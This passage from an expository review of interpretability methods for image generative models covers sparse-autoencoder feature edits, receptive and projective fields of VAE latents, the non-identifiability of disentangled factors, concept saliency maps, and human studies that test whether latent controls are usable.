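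Early edits also had to be strong. Tinaz and colleagues think this is because the original information still got past the edited layer, both through connections that skip it and through a second run of the network without the prompt, which the model uses to strengthen the prompt's effect. A weak response to an edit may therefore mean that the network can reach the same result by another route, as in BEGAN.

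In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single feature can make a requested change. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly and summarised them with SigLIP 2, a network that places pictures and text in a common space. They then matched a request such as "red dress" to the feature whose patches fit it best. Subtracting the summary of "dress" from that of "red dress" helps find a feature for redness rather than for dresses. They added the chosen feature's direction only within the dress and ran 1,000 such tests.

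The best sets of features achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from a reference edit, depending on the generator. The reference edit used the model's internal activity while it generated the target picture, which the single feature didn't have. The absolute scores are probably inflated because the researchers picked the strength that gave the best score in each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results.

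Subtracting the plain object improved the requested change with all 15 sets of features on all three generators. It reduced unwanted changes outside the mask with 14 of the 15 sets on one generator, Nitro, but increased them with all 15 on another, the SANA teacher. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because they select a feature by what activates it, while the spread of an edit depends on what the feature's direction adds to the network. A feature's receptive and projective fields can differ in the same way as a latent factor's.

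Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of parts. One of the 150 autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained reproduced 99.97% of the variance in the generator's activity, but only 1.5% of its features were ever active in the period they checked. Only 0.5% of the features they sampled responded to enough pictures for the search to use them.

These studies measure how changing features alters the picture, so they don't show how features affect one another inside the network. *DifFRACT* (2026) addresses this with transcoders, which approximate what a layer does to its input instead of just reconstructing its activity. On a fast version of FLUX.1, the transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. Because a transcoder describes the layer's calculation in terms of sparse features, a researcher can trace how much one feature contributes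 to another in a later layer. This can link two features whose maps don't overlap, and the researcher can test the link by changing the first feature and measuring the second.

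## Does knowing where a factor acts tell you what it means?

If a latent factor in a face generator changes only the mouth, it could control smiling, lipstick, a moustache or how far apart the lips are. All four would have projective fields in much the same place. You can infer a factor's meaning from where it acts only if factors with different meanings have different projective fields, and often they don't. Several sets of factors with quite different projective fields can also fit the same collection of pictures.

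### Maps from disentangled models

In a disentangled model, each latent factor varies with one underlying property of the data and not with the others. If where a factor acts revealed what it means, these factors should depend on different parts of the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested this in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, using two kinds of VAE whose training encourages disentanglement. The β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty on the latent distributions by a number β. The TC-VAE multiplies only the part of the penalty that measures statistical dependence among the factors. At β = 1, both have the same objective as an ordinary VAE.

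The researchers used MNIST and dSprites, a set of white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, scale, rotation and position. Their models had three latents for MNIST and six for dSprites. They trained 20 models for each dataset and each value of β (1, 5 and 10), 120 in total.

They mapped the receptive field of each latent with Gradient SHAP, which gives pixel i the importance

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂μ/∂xᵢ

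where μ is the latent's inferred mean and x̄ is a baseline image, here all black. The average runs over noisy images at random points between the baseline and the real image. For every pair of latents in a model, they correlated the two maps across pixels and test images, then averaged over the pairs. A low result means that the latents depend on different pixels.

On MNIST, the maps became slightly less alike as β rose, with a rank correlation of −0.15 between β and the similarity of the maps. If that figure pools all 120 models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in ten. On dSprites, the rank correlation was +0.43, so the maps tended to be more alike when the pressure to disentangle was higher.

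Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model with the least similar maps for each dataset. For dSprites, this was a TC-VAE with β = 1, which had no extra pressure to disentangle. Even its maps were hard to interpret. One latent depended on the interior of a square in one image and only on the edges of a square in another, and several latents often depended on the same part of the image.

The black baseline probably exaggerates the overlap. The term xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so on dSprites all the maps fall on the white shape, even if the encoder also uses the black area around it. But the baseline was the same at every β, so it doesn't readily explain why the overlap grew.

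A more serious problem is that β controls the pressure to disentangle but doesn't measure the result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 VAEs for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covering six methods, six strengths of pressure, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and no strength was consistently best. Crabbé and van der Schaar's models with β = 10 may therefore not have been more disentangled than those with β = 1.

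Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger pressure usually made the latents' inferred means more dependent on one another, while values sampled from the latent distributions became less dependent. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied Gradient SHAP to the means, so that greater dependence could partly explain why the dSprites maps grew more alike.

### Different properties, same edges

For dSprites, Crabbé and van der Schaar offer the simpler explanation that an encoder can infer both the position and the scale of a shape from its edges. Edges can also reveal the kind of shape, since a square and an oval of similar size differ mainly along their outlines. A model could separate all three properties perfectly and still infer them from the same pixels.

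Two factors with different meanings can have identical maps. Suppose a dark row of pixels contains a bright bar, and each end of the bar covers half a pixel, pixel L on the left and pixel R on the right. Moving the bar a tenth of a pixel to the right darkens L by 0.1 and brightens R by 0.1. Widening it by the same amount at each end brightens both by 0.1. If the map shows absolute changes, the factors for position and width have identical projective fields. Their receptive fields can also be identical, because an encoder can calculate position from R − L and width from R + L.

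The signs distinguish the two factors. Across the whole row, the absolute maps have a correlation of 1, while the signed maps have a correlation of 0. A signed map therefore gives more information about a factor's meaning than a map that shows only strength, but a person still has to interpret the pattern of signs.

Conversely, encoders can produce different maps for the same digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one MNIST encoder to reconstruct digits, one to remove noise, one to fill in missing pixels and one to classify. They mapped which pixels mattered to each encoder's whole set of latents. Maps from different encoders had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44, roughly the same as earlier research found between where two people look in the same picture. The comparison doesn't include two encoders trained on the same task from different random seeds, so it can't show how much of the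 difference comes from the task.

By contrast, *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) finds that disentanglement goes with easier interpretation in recommendation systems. But its attributions measure how labelled interests, such as film categories, depend on the latents, rather than how the latents depend on the input. A high interpretability score means that different interests rely on different latents. The disentanglement and interpretability scores also come from the same classifiers, which accounts for some of the agreement between them.

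### The same pictures from different factors

So far, each model has had one set of factors to interpret. But the data may not determine which set is right. In the three-pixel model, factor 1 brightens pixels 1 and 2, and factor 2 brightens pixels 2 and 3. One can replace these factors with two mixtures of them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Apart from a change of sign, this rotates the pair of factors by 45 degrees. The original factors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and so do the new ones. Their projective fields are the sum and the difference of the old fields, divided by √2:

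| Factor | Projective field |
| --- | --- |
| z₁ | (1, 1, 0) |
| z₂ | (0, 1, 1) |
| u₁ | (0.71, 1.41, 0.71) |
| u₂ | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

Both versions generate the same images with the same probabilities, even though someone might name the factors "left object" and "right object" from the first two maps, and "overall brightness" and "balance between left and right" from the last two. Before noise is added, the three pixels in both versions have variances of 1, 2 and 1, neighbouring pixels have a covariance of 1, and the end pixels have a covariance of 0. For normally distributed images with a mean of zero, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so no amount of data is enough to tell which version produced it. Rotating the factors by any other angle gives another equally good model.

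Training can still favour one version for reasons unrelated to how the pictures were produced. Training makes a linear VAE's fields orthogonal, so the VAE would learn u₁ and u₂, "brightness" and "balance", even if two separate objects had produced the pictures. Its receptive fields would also have the same shapes as its projective fields. A close match between a factor's receptive and projective fields is therefore no evidence that the factor corresponds to anything in the world.

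Locatello and colleagues prove a much more general result. If two or more latents are independent and their joint distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave that distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces exactly the same pictures from the new latents.

The theorem holds even when the latents don't follow a bell curve. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, you can convert each value to the bell-curve value at the same percentile, rotate those values and convert them back. The new latents are also independent and uniform, but each one mixes all the originals. A method that has only the pictures can't distinguish the disentangled latents from the mixed ones, so it has to rely on assumptions about both the model and the data.

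### Assumptions that settle the choice

A sparse prior can settle the choice between the original and rotated factors when the decoder is linear. Suppose each factor in the three-pixel model is zero in 90% of pictures. The original factors then have an average of 0.2 nonzero values per picture. After the 45-degree rotation, both new factors are nonzero whenever either original factor is, so the average rises to 0.38. A prior that favours zeros therefore gives the original factors a higher probability.

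With a deep decoder, a sparse prior does not guarantee unmixed latents. Locatello and colleagues' theorem also covers the Laplacian, the sparse prior in RG-Flow, because a sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the mixing. The prior may discourage mixtures in practice, but the names given to RG-Flow's latents still need separate evidence.

Labels are a more direct way to establish what a factor means. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* describes a VAE for scientific data that reserves its first few latents for known physical properties. Training pushes each of these latents towards a distribution set by its property, which fixes the latent's meaning. The remaining latents can mix everything else, so their meanings are not fixed.

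The maps can also help settle the choice. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the pixels instead of how their values are distributed. It proves that a model can recover the true factors if each one acts on its own set of pixels and doesn't split into smaller independent parts. Under further conditions, the sets may overlap as long as none contains another. These results hold even if the factors tend to occur together. The paper also lists other information that researchers use, including the order of frames in a video, several views of one scene, and deliberate interventions.

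*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) needs only the weaker condition that no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels. For example, a lighting factor can affect the whole picture while another factor affects only one object. The method starts with an encoder whose latents already match the true ones up to a rotation. It estimates how the pixels depend on the latents around many data points, then picks the rotation that makes this dependence sparsest.

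In the three-pixel model, the original fields have four nonzero entries, the fields after the 45-degree rotation have five, and nearly all other rotations give six. The sparsest factors are therefore "left object" and "right object", while a linear VAE would learn "brightness" and "balance" from the same data.

But the assumption that the true factors have the sparsest fields can be wrong. If brightness and balance had produced the pictures, choosing the sparsest fields would return the wrong pair of factors. Rotating brightness and balance into the sparser pair makes their effects cancel exactly at pixel 3 for one new factor and at pixel 1 for the other. Zheng and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that no rotation produces such exact cancellation, which they argue is rare in nonlinear decoders.

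In tests on rendered images of simple 3D objects, the method turned thoroughly mixed latents into nearly perfect matches for the true ones. On a version of dSprites, it beat the β-VAE and TC-VAE baselines, but its result was limited because the starting encoder only partly met the assumptions. If two factors affect exactly the same pixels, the method can find the pair but can't separate them.

### Starting from a labelled concept

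One can avoid interpreting individual latents by starting with a concept and looking for its direction in the latent space. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, did this for a VAE trained on CelebA with 400 latents. For each attribute, such as smiling, they used 2,000 images and subtracted the average code of the images without the attribute from the average code of those with it. The result is a concept vector, z_c. They then scored each image and calculated how the score depends on its pixels:

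S = z · z_c

map at pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Rotating the latent space doesn't change this method's score or map, because the image's code and the concept vector rotate together. The labels give the concept its meaning, and the map only has to show where in the image the encoder detects it.

For hats and eyebrows, the maps highlighted the expected regions. For smiling, the highlighted regions depended on how the researchers calculated the gradient. Guided backpropagation highlighted mainly the mouth and chin, while a variant that discards more of the weak gradients highlighted the teeth and cheeks. The guided backpropagation map is weak evidence, since the method can give nearly the same map for a network with random weights.

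A concept vector also reflects other attributes that often occur with the concept. Suppose 80% of the people with lipstick in a dataset also wear heavy makeup, and 10% of the others do. If each attribute adds its own shift to the latent code, the "lipstick" vector equals the lipstick shift plus 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1) times the heavy makeup shift. Its map could then highlight the eyes and cheeks as well as the lips. Brocki and Chung give these two attributes as an example of intertwined latent representations.

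They also ran a test with a known answer by adding a blue or black square to some of the photographs and retraining the VAE. In both cases, the concept score clearly separated photographs with a square from those without. The map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the black square's edges. They attribute this to the gradient calculation, which tends to leave dark areas blank. So a blank area in such a map doesn't show that the encoder ignores that part of the picture.

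### What a map can rule out

A projective field can rule out interpretations even when it can't identify the right one. If large enough changes to a factor's value, tested from many starting codes, never alter the mouth, that factor doesn't control smiling by itself. If the factor changes only the mouth, it doesn't control hair colour, the direction of the light or the angle of the head, but it could still control smiling, lipstick or a moustache.

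Swapping a factor's value and decoding the result shows directly what the factor does in the generated picture. The conclusion applies only to the codes and sizes of change that the researcher tried.

Receptive fields rule out fewer meanings. An encoder might infer a smile from narrowed eyes and raised cheeks, so a factor could still represent smiling even if its map leaves out the mouth. If several regions provide the same evidence, covering one of them doesn't change the factor's value. Gradient maps can also miss a region, as they did with the black square.

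### Testing an interpretation with new edits

To choose between the remaining interpretations, a researcher can predict how changing the factor would alter new pictures under each one, then decode the pictures to check. If the mouth factor codes smiling, raising it should lift the corners of the mouth without changing the colour of the lips. If it codes lipstick, only the colour should change. The test should start from codes the researcher didn't use to form the interpretation, including difficult cases such as beards and faces in profile. Writing the predictions down before decoding makes it harder to explain away a surprising result.

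The predictions should also cover what won't change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show why in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and used them to study features that sparse autoencoders had found in two language models. Most features responded to only one of these properties, so an observer could easily have given each a simple label. But changing the feature most strongly associated with one property often changed several properties of the output.

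The effect of changing one feature also barely depended on whether another had changed. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a feature can act separately from others without being selective for one property. Similarly, an image factor may have more than one meaning even if its map doesn't overlap with any other factor's map. For example, it could be the only factor that affects the mouth and still change both the mouth's expression and its colour.

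Researchers can automate tests of this kind. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes a procedure that swaps groups of latents between two samples, decodes the results and uses a pretrained classifier to identify which property changed. Repeating this over many swaps links groups of latents to named properties. Like the segmentation network that labelled units in *GAN Dissection*, the classifier can find only properties it already recognises.

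### Can people use the factor?

A person who understands a factor should be able to use it to make a picture they want. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a starting picture, a target picture and a control for each latent. Moving the controls changed the starting picture, and participants had to match the target closely enough to finish. If they tried for 30 to 45 seconds without success, they could skip to the next target.

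The researchers ran the test online with dSprites, MNIST and a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For dSprites and the curves, they also included an ideal model whose latents were the true factors. The table shows the average share of targets that participants matched, for models with five latents:

| Model | dSprites | Curves | MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
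| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| TC-VAE | – | – | 62% |
| TC-VAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

Ross and colleagues also tried a more familiar test, in which participants looked at example pictures for one latent and guessed whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. The test didn't reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. On the curves, participants who saw the examples grouped by value did better with the plain autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). People could match pictures by eye without working out what the latent did. Some of the true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures, because a shape turned by almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that hasn't turned.

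That result is a reason to be cautious about the rows of pictures papers often print to show what a latent means. A reader can find a row convincing and still not know how changing the latent will affect another picture.

In a separate study, ten people talked through the MNIST task and named the controls where they could. For the model trained with digit labels, several people independently described one control as rotation. For the TC-VAE without labels, people described a single control as "thickness", "closedness" and a change from 0 to 1. Only about a fifth of participants could name any control of the plain autoencoder. Independent agreement on a name is useful evidence that a factor has a meaning people can recognise, and it does not require a list of true factors.

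People can sometimes succeed at the task without understanding the controls. When they couldn't work out the controls, many moved them one at a time and watched whether the match score went up. Eight of the ten said that the score didn't reflect how similar the digits looked to them. The method suits small models best, because nobody can keep track of hundreds of controls at once. For a large image generator, a researcher would first have to choose a few factors to test, and could use maps to do so.
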